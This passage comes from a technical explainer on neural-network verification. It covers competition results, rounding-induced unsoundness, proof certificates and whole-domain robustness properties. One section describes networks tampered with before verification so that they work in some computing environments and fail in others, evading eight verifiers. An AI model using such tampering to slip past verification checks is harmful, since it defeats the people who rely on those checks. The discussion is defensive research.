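Beta-CROWN solved the most queries on MNIST, but BaDNB solved about 500 more than beta-CROWN on CIFAR-10. To see how the tools complement each other, König and colleagues calculated each verifier's marginal contribution, the number of queries that would remain unsolved without it. Among the GPU tools, beta-CROWN's marginal contribution on MNIST was close to zero because at least one of the other two could solve almost every query it did. BaDNB accounted for 90% of the total marginal contribution on CIFAR-10.

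These differences are only partly due to the algorithms. BaDNB failed on many MNIST networks because it did not support their structure or stopped with an unexplained error, and the other two GPU tools had similar problems on CIFAR-10. Neurify rejected many MNIST networks because of their input format. Such failures matter to users, but fixing many of them would not require a better verification method.

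The CIFAR-10 results are also limited evidence of how well the tools prove properties. Of the 2,364 queries that at least one GPU tool solved, 2,262 ended in a counterexample and only 102 in a proof, so BaDNB's lead consists mostly of counterexamples. On MNIST, 2,180 solved queries ended in a proof and 128 in a counterexample.

If different verifiers solve different queries, a user can run several at once and stop as soon as one finishes. König and colleagues estimated the benefit by comparing two CPU tools given half an hour each with one tool given a full hour. On MNIST, the best pair, VeriNet and nnenum, solved 1,817 queries, only 18 (about 1%) more than VeriNet, the best single tool. On CIFAR-10, the best pair, Neurify and VeriNet, solved 963, about 5% more than the 915 solved by Neurify, the best single tool.

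The best tool also depended on the radius. On MNIST, Marabou solved far fewer queries than most other CPU tools at small radii, but matched or beat them at the largest ones. The study also found no single best tool in the 2022 competition results. For example, nnenum and PeregriNN did similarly well on fully connected networks, but each solved many instances that the other did not.

In the 2026 competition, alpha-beta-CROWN came closer to winning everywhere. The two findings are compatible because the competition used newer versions of the tools, which their developers had tuned and adapted to the networks in advance. Vibecheck also beat alpha-beta-CROWN by one instance on TinyImageNet, so a second tool could still occasionally solve something the winner could not.

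König and colleagues also question whether comparing tools on machines with the same rental price is fair. A GPU tool can use the whole GPU for a single query, whereas many CPU tools can run a separate query on each core. A test that runs one query at a time may therefore understate how much a user with thousands of queries could get from a machine with many cores. To correct for this, they divided the GPU tools' time limit by 46.9, based on cloud prices, which left about 77 seconds per query. Beta-CROWN and MN-BaB were still the most cost-efficient in many of the comparisons, though König and colleagues describe the calculation as only illustrative. The VNN-COMP organisers proposed a mode in which tools receive many queries at once, first in 2022 and again in 2026.

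## When a verifier's answer can be wrong

A verifier's report of "proved" protects someone who uses the network only if three separate claims are true:

1. The algorithm is sound over the real numbers.
2. The program implements the algorithm correctly.
3. The deployed network computes the function that the verifier analysed.

Researchers usually prove the first claim as a theorem. The second can fail because of a programming error or the verifier's rounding. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) mentions that both Reluplex and the complete verifier MIPVerify had occasionally given wrong results on large benchmarks. DeepZ and DeepPoly account for their own rounding errors by rounding outwards, so their bounds contain the network's exact output. This does not establish the third claim, because the deployed network also rounds and so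 does not compute the exact output.

### How rounding changes the network

Computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent 16,777,216 (which is 2²⁴) but not 16,777,217. Adding from left to right therefore gives

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 = 0,

because the first sum rounds back down to 16,777,216. In a different order, the result is correct:

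16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 = 1.

Double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, gives 1 in both orders.

A neuron may add up thousands of products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images the network processes at once. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many parallel units, so the order can also change from one run to the next. The same weights and input can therefore give several different outputs, and a verifier's bounds may be correct for the exact output but not contain all of these.

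The differences are normally tiny. Rounding changes a single-precision number by at most about one part in 17 million, although the errors add up over many operations. On an ordinary network, these errors are much too small to affect a proof with a margin of 0.1, but they could invalidate one with a margin of 0.0000001.

### What studies of floating-point error found

Jia and Rinard looked for inputs that broke properties MIPVerify had reported as proved. They trained one small convolutional network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and chose borderline images, for which the smallest margin in the region was barely above zero. They tested 32 images per network on five implementations of the convolutional layers, 320 cases in total. In 82 cases, they found an input inside the region that the real network classified differently. Every implementation failed at least once, and a fast convolution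 method with larger rounding errors failed most often, in 32 of its 64 cases.

CROWN did not make this mistake on the MNIST images. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original images, but its bounds were too loose to prove it for any of the borderline versions. This imprecision acted as a safety margin, but the margin is not guaranteed to be large enough. On a network that Jia and Rinard built to show this, CROWN reported robustness, but all five implementations violated it.

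*No Soundness in the Real World* tests eight verifiers on an MNIST network that was tampered with before verification so that it would work normally in some computing environments and fail in others. On one graphics processor, an altered version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when it received them one at a time. Each verifier, including DeepZ, DeepPoly, beta-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, missed the bad behaviour in at least two of the four kinds of alteration, so none was sound for the deployed networks.

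Both studies were designed to find failures, so they do not measure how often rounding invalidates proofs about ordinary networks and images. Their results matter most to someone who relies on a verifier to check a network from an untrusted source.

Jia and Rinard reject the idea of proving robustness at a radius of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the numerical error is smaller than the difference between the two radii. Exact arithmetic in the verifier solves the problem only if the deployed network also uses it.

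A better approach is to fix the precision and the order of operations in the deployed network and make the verifier follow them. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that interval analysis with outward rounding is then sound for the deployed network too. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover the worst one, and finding it may be NP-hard. Another option is a quantised network, which restricts weights and neuron values to coarse steps. If the steps are large enough, rounding to the nearest one removes the error completely.

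Verifiers can also analyse the code that runs the network, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents 912 test problems of this kind, written in C, and uses them to evaluate eight software verifiers. The largest networks tested have 170,000 parameters, far fewer than VGG-16.

### Counterexamples that hold on only one machine

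Rounding affects counterexamples as well as proofs. In 2025, the VNN-COMP organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the tools twice. The official scoring accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property on the organisers' machine with no tolerance. The other scoring allowed a tolerance of one millionth. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told the participants that the choice of scoring only swapped fifth and sixth place.

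The tolerance had a much larger effect on the number of penalties, which rose from 62 to 495. A counterexample that the organisers accept also counts as evidence against every tool that reported the property as proved. The figures in Kaulen and colleagues' 2025 competition report show that all 433 additional penalties were for incorrect "proved" answers of this kind. SobolBox, which bases its "proved" answers on sampling, received 382 of them. The other 51 went to CORA, NNV, NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

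A tolerance can even make a correct proof look wrong. In the example network, y is at most 2 on the whole input square. At the input (1, 0), y is exactly 2, which satisfies the property. With a tolerance of one millionth, this input counts as a violation, and a verifier that had correctly proved the property would lose 150 points.

The 2026 rules prevent this. A counterexample's input must lie in the input region, without any tolerance. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of the software, on the processor of the team's chosen machine. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is valid and overrides any reported proof. If the output violates it only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets full points, but tools that reported a proof are not penalised.

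Two tools can therefore give opposite answers and both earn points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. It makes scoring reproducible, but the verdict on a borderline input still depends on the organisers' software and hardware.

### Tests with known answers

At the competition, a false proof is normally detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. Otherwise, it earns 10 points, the same as a correct proof. Two benchmarks address this by using queries whose answers the designers know in advance.

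The 2026 version of SoundnessBench, which contains planted counterexamples, has two networks and 60 instances. SuperSimple's standard attack found none of the counterexamples, while Alpha-beta-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39.

SAT-ReLU consists of 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas, in much the same way as the NP-completeness proof. The formulas have between 2 and 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses, and half of them have a solution. A counterexample is valid only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, so one with an input of 0.999999 does not count. The benchmark therefore strictly tests both a tool's logic and its handling of rounding.

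The table shows the results for both benchmarks and each tool's penalties across the whole regular track. A dash means the tool either did not enter or solved nothing.

| Tool | SoundnessBench: proved / refuted / penalised | SAT-ReLU: proved / refuted / penalised | All penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 14 / 45 / 1 | 50 / 50 / 0 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 / 39 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 | 0 |
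| PyRAT | 14 / 7 / 0 | 39 / 50 / 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 / 13 / 8 | 50 / 50 / 0 | 94 |
| CORA | 14 / 0 / 0 | 50 / 49 / 1 | 1 |
| Bright | – | 50 / 50 / 0 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 / 14 / 0 | 0 / 50 / 0 | 0 |
| NNV | – | 0 / 50 / 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 / 0 / 0 | 31 / 34 / 14 | 14 |
| ACT | – | 1 / 50 / 0 | 10 |
| SobolBox | – | 0 / 49 / 0 | 2 |
| nnenum | – | 3 / 28 / 0 | 58 |
| Agate | – | 1 / 0 / 42 | 955 |

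Four tools solved all of SAT-ReLU without an error. On SoundnessBench, CORA proved 14 properties, found no counterexamples and gave no answer on the rest, as one would expect from a sound verifier with a weak attack.

The penalties include missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so they are not a count of false proofs. Agate is the clearest example, because a bug made its counterexamples invalid. Agate received 661 of its 955 penalties on safeNLP, the benchmark of small text classifiers, where 662 properties are false.

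NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on safeNLP and the other 8 on SoundnessBench. Of the 1,080 safeNLP properties, 418 are true, and NeuralSAT proved 390 of those. That leaves 28 true properties, so at least 58 of the 86 penalties were for false properties. In each of those cases, NeuralSAT either reported a false proof or returned an invalid counterexample, but the published totals do not show which.

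The 2025 and 2026 competition reports list the same version of NeuralSAT. That version received only five penalties under the exact rule in 2025, when safeNLP was already a benchmark. If the listing is correct, the increase in penalties may come from the new rules or file format rather than from new errors in NeuralSAT's proofs. For example, an input that lies outside the region by a rounding error is no longer valid.

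Alpha-beta-CROWN's single penalty came on SoundnessBench, which its own developers proposed. The totals do not show whether the penalty was for a false proof or an invalid counterexample. Five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had no penalties. This is good evidence that they are reliable on benchmarks with known answers, but weaker evidence elsewhere, where a false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample.

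### ACT's 200 vision transformer proofs

In 2026, ACT surprisingly reported all 200 instances of the vision transformer benchmark as proved, although it came tenth overall. Alpha-beta-CROWN was next with 123, followed by Vibecheck with 111 and PyRAT with 70. No tool reported a counterexample, so ACT received no penalty.

The lack of a penalty is weak evidence of soundness here. The benchmark excludes images on which an attack with 1,000 restarts succeeded, so most of the remaining properties may well be true, and any false ones would be hard to expose. According to its own description, the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. The description refers readers to the SoundnessBench paper for tests that include vision transformers.

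Some of the other evidence suggests caution. ACT proved far fewer properties than the leading tools on several ordinary image benchmarks. On CIFAR-100, for example, it proved 35, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 127. ACT also received ten penalties elsewhere. At least two were for claiming counterexamples to true properties, and at least seven concerned false properties. It did not enter SoundnessBench.

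On the other hand, ACT contains a check for unsound bounds, which runs the network on sample inputs and compares the results with the computed bounds. It also gave no wrong answers on SAT-ReLU. The result could be due to a method that suits transformers particularly well or to a programming error. Nobody appears to have published a correction or an explanation.

A valid counterexample to any of the 77 instances that alpha-beta-CROWN left open would prove ACT wrong, but more failed attacks would not establish that ACT's proofs are correct. Without ACT's 200 proofs, alpha-beta-CROWN would have scored 100 on this benchmark instead of 61.5, but every tool would have kept its place in the competition ranking.

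### Proofs that another program can check

VNN-COMP requires verifiers to supply evidence when they report a counterexample, but not when they report that they have proved a property. With proof production, a verifier would also output a certificate, a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check.

For branch and bound, a certificate can consist of the splits and, for each final case, the multiples of the known inequalities that add up to the bound. To prove that y is at most 2.5 in the example network, it would contain these three cases:

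- z1 ≤ 0: y = ReLU(z2) ≤ 0.5·z2 + 1 = 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1. Adding half of x1 ≤ 1 and half of −x2 ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.
- z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0: y = x1 + x2. Adding x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.
- z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0: y = 2·x1. Doubling x1 ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.

The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole square, adds up the inequalities and compares each result with 2.5. The first case uses the upper line for a neuron with inputs between −2 and 2, so the certificate must also justify those two bounds. If the verifier used cutting planes, the certificate must justify each of them as well.

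The checker does not have to choose splits or optimise anything, and it can use exact fractions even if the verifier used floating-point numbers. Any permitted slope or multiplier gives a valid bound, so a rounding error in one of these values can make the bound looser but not wrong. The proof may still fail the check if the original bound only just proved the property.

A certificate grows with the number of cases in the search. Beta-CROWN examined an average of 208,018 cases per query on CIFAR-10 Base, and about half the cases in such a tree are final. If each final case needs 1,000 numbers of four bytes, the certificate is about 400 megabytes. GCP-CROWN's average of 2,581 cases would need about 5 megabytes, plus the justifications for its cuts. A method that shortens the search can therefore make the proof much easier to store and check.

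Checking should take fewer operations than the search. The checker needs roughly one backward substitution for each final case, whereas the verifier repeats this step many times to optimise its bounds and also bounds the cases it later splits. But exact fractions are slow to compute with and do not suit graphics processors, so the check could still take longer than the search.

Omri Isac and colleagues published a method for producing proofs in 2022, and NeuralSAT's developers presented another in 2025. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. If proofs had been mandatory, the organisers could have checked ACT's 200 answers directly.

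A valid certificate removes the need to trust the verifier, which may contain a lot of code and depend on a commercial solver. The user still has to trust the checker, including the part that reads the network and property files, but the checker is small enough that someone might prove it correct. A certificate over the real numbers does not establish the third claim, that the deployed network computes the same function. To establish that, the certificate would also have to bound the rounding errors for a specified precision and for every order of operations that the deployed system can use.

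## Why a small region is provable and the whole input space usually is not

Most of the proofs in the competition results cover a small box around one input, but anyone who deploys a network would rather have a guarantee for every input it can receive. Such a whole-domain property differs from a local one only in its larger input region, and a complete verifier can in principle prove or disprove it. In practice, most successful whole-domain proofs are for networks with a handful of inputs or at most a few thousand neurons.

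### How difficulty grows with the region

The usual explanation has four steps:

1. A larger region makes more neurons unstable.
2. Each unstable neuron adds relaxation error to the bounds.
3. When the total error exceeds the property's margin, the verifier has to split the query into cases.
4. The number of cases can double with every neuron it splits.

If a neuron's input takes both signs on one region, the neuron is unstable there and on every larger region that contains that region. Consider a neuron in the first hidden layer whose input is c at the centre of the box. If each network input can change by up to r, the neuron's input can change by up to r times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The neuron is unstable exactly when this amount exceeds |c|, which gives it a critical radius. Neurons in later layers have no such simple formula.

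Removing every neuron that is inactive on the whole domain, and merging every neuron that is active on the whole domain into the next layer, would not change the network's output. All of the network's nonlinearity on the domain therefore comes from unstable neurons, which are active for some inputs and inactive for others.

The second step follows from the triangle relaxation. The gap between ReLU and its upper line is largest at z = 0, where it is −u·l/(u − l). With l = c − w and u = c + w, this equals

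(w² − c²)/(2w).

The gap is zero at the critical radius and approaches w/2 as the region grows, so for large regions it is roughly proportional to the radius.

In the example network, a box of radius r around the point (0.5, 0) gives both neurons c = 0.5 and w = 2r. When r is below 0.25, both neurons are always active, so y = 2·x1 and the linear bounds are exact. When r is above 0.25, the two upper lines give y ≤ 0.75 + 3r, but the true maximum is 1 + 2r, so the bound is too high by r − 0.25.

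| Input region | Unstable neurons | Upper bound on y | True maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radius 0.2 around (0.5, 0) | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Radius 0.3 around (0.5, 0) | 2 | 1.65 | 1.6 |
| Radius 0.5 around (0.5, 0) | 2 | 2.25 | 2 |
| Full square | 2 | 3 | 2 |

At radius 0.2, a verifier can prove any true upper bound on y in a single pass. At radius 0.5, proving that y is at most 2.1 takes three ReLU cases.

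The other steps usually hold, but they have exceptions. An unstable neuron may not affect the bound that the proof needs. For example, at radius 0.5, CROWN's lower bound on y is 0, which is the true minimum. Joint constraints can remove error without any splitting, and a proof may need only a few of the possible cases. Since verification is NP-complete, some networks probably take exponential time to verify with any method.

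It is hard to test the argument by increasing ε, because a larger region also contains more real counterexamples. A tool called ReluSplitter avoids this problem by rewriting a network so that some stable neurons become unstable while the function and the region stay the same. Ladner and colleagues include a 2026 benchmark of 120 original and rewritten queries, with three times the time limit for the rewritten ones. SuperSimple, which never splits, solved 52 of them and PyRAT solved 94, while alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120. The best tools could therefore handle the extra unstable neurons at this scale, but the published totals combine original and rewritten queries, so we can't tell from them how much harder the extra unstable neurons made the queries.

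### Covering the space with small boxes

Even if small boxes are easy to verify, the number needed to cover the whole input space grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A cube of radius 1/255 has sides of 2/255, so covering the space of n inputs that each range from 0 to 1 takes at least 127.5ⁿ cubes. That is about 3 × 10¹⁰ cubes for five inputs and about 10⁶⁴⁶⁸ for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image.

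A verifier could process the first number of cases. In the Clip-and-Verify experiments, alpha-beta-CROWN processed about 1.2 million cases per second on a very small control network. At that rate, the cases for five inputs would take less than eight hours. No conceivable computer could process the second number of cases.

In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) note that proofs for some neighbourhoods imply nothing about the others, and that each local proof takes noticeable time. A developer therefore cannot cover the remaining inputs by verifying many sample images.

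Verifiers split the input space adaptively rather than on a uniform grid, so they can prove large parts of it at once and use small boxes only where the bound is too loose. In the example, three boxes were enough to prove that y is at most 2.5 on the full square. A grid of boxes with radius 1/255 would need more than 65,000, because each side of the square has length 2 and takes at least 255 boxes to cover.

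How much adaptive splitting reduces the number of boxes depends on where the network comes close to violating the property. If it does so only around a few isolated points, the verifier can avoid nearly all of the grid. But if it does so along a whole surface, such as a classifier's boundary between two classes, the verifier may need boxes of radius 1/255 everywhere along that surface. Adaptive splitting then reduces the count only by about the factor that one dimension contributes. For 3,072 inputs, the count falls from about 10⁶⁴⁶⁸ to about 10⁶⁴⁶⁶.

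ReLU splitting divides the problem into regions that can stretch across the whole input space, so it doesn't need a grid of small boxes. If a network is linear, a verifier can check the whole input space in one pass, even with 3,072 input dimensions. The covering numbers therefore rule out assembling a whole-domain proof from local ones, but they don't give a lower bound on the work every verifier has to do.

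### Whole-domain proofs that succeed

Several competition benchmarks ask about an entire domain, or large parts of one, and the best tools solve them completely.

**Cersyve** contains safety certificates for control systems. A certificate is a network that marks some states as safe. The verifier has to prove that every marked state satisfies the safety constraint and that the controller never takes the system from a marked state to an unmarked one. The input region is the whole bounded state space, which has two to six variables. Alpha-beta-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each solved all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six, under time limits that averaged about a minute and a half. SuperSimple found the six counterexamples but proved none of the other instances, as one would expect if these regions are too large for a single linear bound.

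**LSNC** concerns Lyapunov stability. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it decreases at every time step, so the system has to approach the target. Each query covers a randomly chosen ring of states with V between the limits c₁ and c₂. The inner limit keeps the query away from the target, where V stops decreasing and the margin shrinks to zero. The proofs apply to a simplified drone model, in which a small ReLU network trained to imitate the drone's motion replaces the real equations.

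TLLVerifyBench uses two-level lattice networks, which combine a set of linear functions by taking minima and then a maximum. The networks have only two inputs, and each query covers the whole square from −2 to 2. Five tools solved all 32 instances. One of them, SobolBox, relies on sampling, so good testing can be enough to get every answer right in two dimensions.

SAT-ReLU, the benchmark built from logical formulas, is also a whole-domain problem, because each input can take any value from 0 to 1.

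| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Region of each query | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cersyve | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | Whole state space | 6 proved, 6 refuted |
| LSNC | 6 | 275 | A ring of states | 68 proved, 12 refuted |
| TLLVerifyBench | 2 | 17,000–67 million | Whole square | 20 proved, 12 refuted |
| SAT-ReLU | 2–100 | 100–35,000 | Whole cube | 50 proved, 50 refuted |

Verification over many time steps usually starts from a tiny region, even with few variables. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for systems with neural network controllers. In one benchmark, the task is to determine whether a simple car reaches its goal within ten seconds. The starting positions span only 0.05 in each direction, and the angle and speed vary by 0.01. The controller has 500 neurons and acts every 0.2 seconds, so covering the full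 ten seconds means analysing 50 copies of it, or 25,000 neurons, along with the errors that build up from step to step. Akinwande and colleagues call scalability the central obstacle in this field.

Cersyve avoids analysing the long chain of steps. If one step from any state in the marked set stays in the set, so does any number of steps. The verifier therefore has to analyse the controller only once, but over a much larger region.

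### Does input dimension matter more than size?

The lattice networks are limited evidence that size hardly matters when there are only two inputs, because their 67 million parameters overstate their complexity. The largest networks combine only 64 linear functions, and their developer stacked several computation paths into one fully connected network, which left the weight matrices full of zeros. The output limits are also random numbers, so many of the properties probably hold or fail by a wide margin.

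Geometry gives a better reason to expect that dimension matters. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive along a straight line if there are two inputs, or a flat surface if there are more. With k neurons and n inputs, these surfaces cut the input space into at most

C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, n)

pieces, where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of k. For 50 neurons and two inputs, that is 1,276 pieces. Five inputs allow about 2.4 million. With 50 or more inputs, all 2⁵⁰ combinations can occur, or about 10¹⁵. Every extra layer can divide the pieces further, but for a fixed depth and number of inputs, their number grows only polynomially with the width of the layers. With few inputs, most combinations of active and inactive neurons simply never occur.

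Low-dimensional queries can still take a lot of computation. Without clipping, alpha-beta-CROWN needed 142 million cases for LSNC. Some high-dimensional queries can also be solved, including SAT-ReLU instances with up to 100 inputs, for which a grid of radius 1/255 would need about 10²¹⁰ cubes.

Parameter count is the weakest guide to whether a property can be proved, as the local proofs for VGG-16 show. The difficulty seems to depend on how many combinations of neuron states can occur in the region and how many of those come close to violating the property. Input dimension limits the number of combinations that can occur, which is probably why most successful proofs over the whole input space involve few inputs. However, these benchmarks differ in many other ways, and none of them varies only the input dimension.

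### Robustness at every input is the wrong property

A natural whole-domain version of local robustness would require any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same class. No useful classifier has this property. Suppose the example network labels an input "high" if y is above 1 and "low" otherwise. It labels (0.4995, 0) "low", since y is 0.999 there, and (0.5005, 0) "high", since y is 1.001. These inputs are 0.001 apart, and for any smaller ε there is a closer pair with different labels.

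The same happens wherever two classes meet. Only a network that assigns every input the same class can satisfy the property, so even a perfect verifier would refute it for every useful network. A better relaxation or faster hardware cannot change that, so the property has to change.

Some earlier methods for checking fairness group inputs by categorical features, such as type of job, and compare only inputs in the same group. Within a group, continuous inputs are still not allowed to change the class, so the approach does not work for robustness in general.

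### Confidence thresholds and two copies of the network

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, make an exception for uncertain predictions. For all inputs x and x′ within the permitted distance, they require:

if the confidence at x is above κ, then x and x′ have the same class.

The confidence is the network's highest class probability. Near a boundary it should be low, and then the property demands nothing.

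This is a relational property, because it compares two runs of the network. A verifier can handle it by placing two copies of the network side by side, one for x and one for x′, and treating them as a single larger network. That doubles the number of inputs and neurons. If each copy has k unstable neurons, the number of combinations of neuron states rises from 2ᵏ to 4ᵏ.

The verifier also has to track how the copies are related. Suppose we want to prove that y changes by at most 0.2 when each input of the example network changes by at most 0.1. Even exact bounds on the separate copies, [0, 2] for both, allow a change of 2. Comparing the copies neuron by neuron reduces this to 0.4, because each ReLU input changes by at most 0.2 and a ReLU never magnifies a change. If the verifier also accounts for the two neurons sharing their inputs, it gets the exact bound of 0.2.

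Athavale and colleagues built their method on Marabou and tested it on networks with up to 50 neurons, trained on four tabular datasets. On a German credit dataset, they found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. On the other three, they proved robustness for all confidence values above 0.5, in 50 seconds or less.

The results for a confidence threshold of 0.5 are weaker than they seem. One of these networks predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. With only two classes, its confidence is always at least 0.5, so the threshold excludes little more than ties. At all but the smallest distances, a network can pass such a test only if it assigns the same class to every input reachable through a series of permitted changes. The proof may mainly reflect how little this network's predicted class varies.

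The method also approximates the class probabilities. The error is at most about 0.01 for two classes but can reach 0.34 for five. A five-class proof that uses a probability threshold of 0.5 would therefore guarantee the real network's robustness only for inputs it classifies with a probability above 0.84.

They also checked fairness, meaning that changing only a sensitive attribute must not alter a confident prediction. For the German credit network, they proved this for gender and for age in about ten seconds each. For a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, they found counterexamples for ethnicity even at a confidence of 0.99. At 0.999 they found a proof after almost three hours, but it covers only predictions about which the network is almost certain.

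### The smallest confidence that guarantees robustness

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's verifier, VHAGaR, searches for the lowest confidence at which the network is robust everywhere. They define confidence as the margin between the score of the chosen class and the next highest score. In the example, y changes by at most 2ε, so with ε = 0.1 every input whose y is more than 0.2 from the boundary keeps its label.

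VHAGaR encodes the two-copy problem as a mixed-integer program and adds known relations between the copies. It also runs attacks on many inputs at once to find confident predictions that a small change can overturn. If it runs out of time, it returns lower and upper bounds on the required margin. With a three-hour limit, these bounds were on average 1.9 points apart on the networks' score scale, compared with 154.7 for Marabou.

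The table shows results for changes of up to ε to each pixel, averaged over pairs of an original class and a wrong class. Margins are percentages of the highest margin the network can reach on any image, including pure noise.

| Network | Neurons | ε | Margin needed | Highest margin in dataset | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 100 | 0.05 | 57–58% | 73% | 4 min |
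| MNIST, adversarial training | 100 | 0.1 | 80–81% | 73% | 0.4 min |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% | 180 min |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 550 | 0.1 | 49–59% | 30% | 166 min |
| MNIST, larger convolutional | 2,077 | 0.05 | 25% | 42% | 5 min |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 30–59% | 46% | 178 min |

These proofs cover the whole input domain, which has 784 dimensions, and are strong evidence that high dimension alone does not rule out such proofs. For the network with 2,077 neurons, VHAGaR took five minutes to find the required margin almost exactly. But the networks are tiny compared with those in local verification, and each proof covers only one wrong class.

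A proof can also be correct but useless. On the small convolutional network at ε = 0.1, the guarantee covers only images with a margin of at least 49%, but the highest margin in the dataset is 30%, so it probably applies to no real image. One reason the required margin is so high is that the property covers every possible image, including meaningless patterns, some of which may get very confident predictions. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that excluding these patterns would require a formal description of meaningful images, which generally does not exist.

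Testing would have underestimated the required margin. An estimate from 70,000 dataset images was on average about nine times lower than VHAGaR's lower bound.

### Networks with a small Lipschitz constant

If a network's Lipschitz constant is K, a change of size ε in the input changes the output by at most K·ε. This guarantee can cover every input in the whole input space. However, finding the exact constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, and so is approximating it well (Jordan and Dimakis, 2021, *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models*). The product of the layers' constants is an upper bound that is easier to compute.

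This bound's tightness for the example network depends on the norm. In the Euclidean norm, each of the two layers has a constant of √2, so their product is 2, the true value. In the maximum norm, each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, twice the true value.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, train networks to keep this product small and add an extra output that means "no answer". The network gives a class only if its score leads by enough that no change of size ε to the input could let another class overtake it. For two classes i and j with constants Kᵢ and Kⱼ, a lead of more than (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)·ε is enough.

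A form of robustness can hold everywhere if the network gives no answer whenever a change of up to ε/2 might alter the class. Any two inputs within ε of each other that both get an answer must then get the same one, because their midpoint is within ε/2 of both and so shares the class of each. The proof needs no splitting, and it does not become harder for larger domains.

The table shows their results for changes of Euclidean size up to ε. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which it is guaranteed that no such change alters the class.

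| Dataset | ε | Accuracy without the guarantee | Verified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 36/255 | 35.5% | 22.4% |

Checking the whole CIFAR-10 test set took 0.4 seconds, but the radius is small. A perturbation of size 36/255 spread evenly over all 3,072 values of an image changes each value by about two thirds of one brightness step.

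The method depends on special training. On CIFAR-10, the layer product was on the order of ten million for an ordinarily trained network and 15.8 for one that Leino and colleagues trained for the method. The true constant of their network was at least 11.0. The training also lowered ordinary accuracy from 85.7% to 77.0%. They found the layer product too loose for the maximum norm, which most of the competition's image benchmarks use.

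The whole-domain guarantee also doesn't cover how often the network answers, so a network that always refuses would satisfy it. To find out whether the guarantee is useful, researchers have to measure verified accuracy on test images, which again relies on sampling.

### Relational properties at VNN-COMP 2026

Roy and colleagues' VNN-LIB 2.0 format can directly describe two runs of the same network, which the competition's old query format could not do. Two new benchmarks in the 2026 extended track depend on the new format. Each has 50 queries on networks from the ACAS Xu aircraft system, with an average time limit of 100 seconds.

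| Tool | Isomorphism: proved / refuted | Monotonicity: proved / refuted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 46 / 4 | 0 / 50 |
| PyRAT | 40 / 0 | 0 / 50 |
| Vibecheck | 34 / 4 | 0 / 50 |
| CORA | 28 / 4 | 0 / 47 |
| NNV | – | 0 / 50 |

Monotonicity normally means that raising a certain input never lowers the output. The isomorphism queries presumably compare two networks that should behave alike. Ladner and colleagues published the results before receiving a description of either benchmark, so their report does not state the exact properties or input regions. The 46 isomorphism proofs show that verifiers can handle relations on networks with 300 neurons, but the proofs may cover the whole flight domain or only small parts of it.

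The monotonicity results are even weaker evidence about what is provable, because all 50 properties are false and a single pair of inputs is enough to refute each one. Verifiers can prove monotonicity in other cases. For example, alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 194 instances in nn4sys, a benchmark of networks for computer systems that includes monotonicity among several kinds of property.

Some properties can be proved from the weights alone, however large the region. In the example network, x1 has a positive weight in both neurons, and both neurons have positive weights in y, so raising x1 can never lower y, whatever the value of the other input.

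## Behaviour without a formal definition, and language models

Monotonicity, like every other property so far, is a formula over a network's inputs and outputs. Much of what people want from an AI system has no such formula. A company may want a guarantee that its chatbot never deceives a user, but nobody can write down the set of deceptive texts. Without a definition of that set, a verifier has no property to check, however tight its bounds are.

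### Borrowing a label

Nobody has a formula for "this image shows a stop sign", but local robustness can be specified without one, and the only human judgement it needs is the label of one photograph. If a person labels the photograph "stop sign", it is reasonable to assume that changing each pixel by at most 1/255 doesn't turn it into a picture of something else. The images within that range form a box, and "the network labels every image in this box as a stop sign" is a formula.

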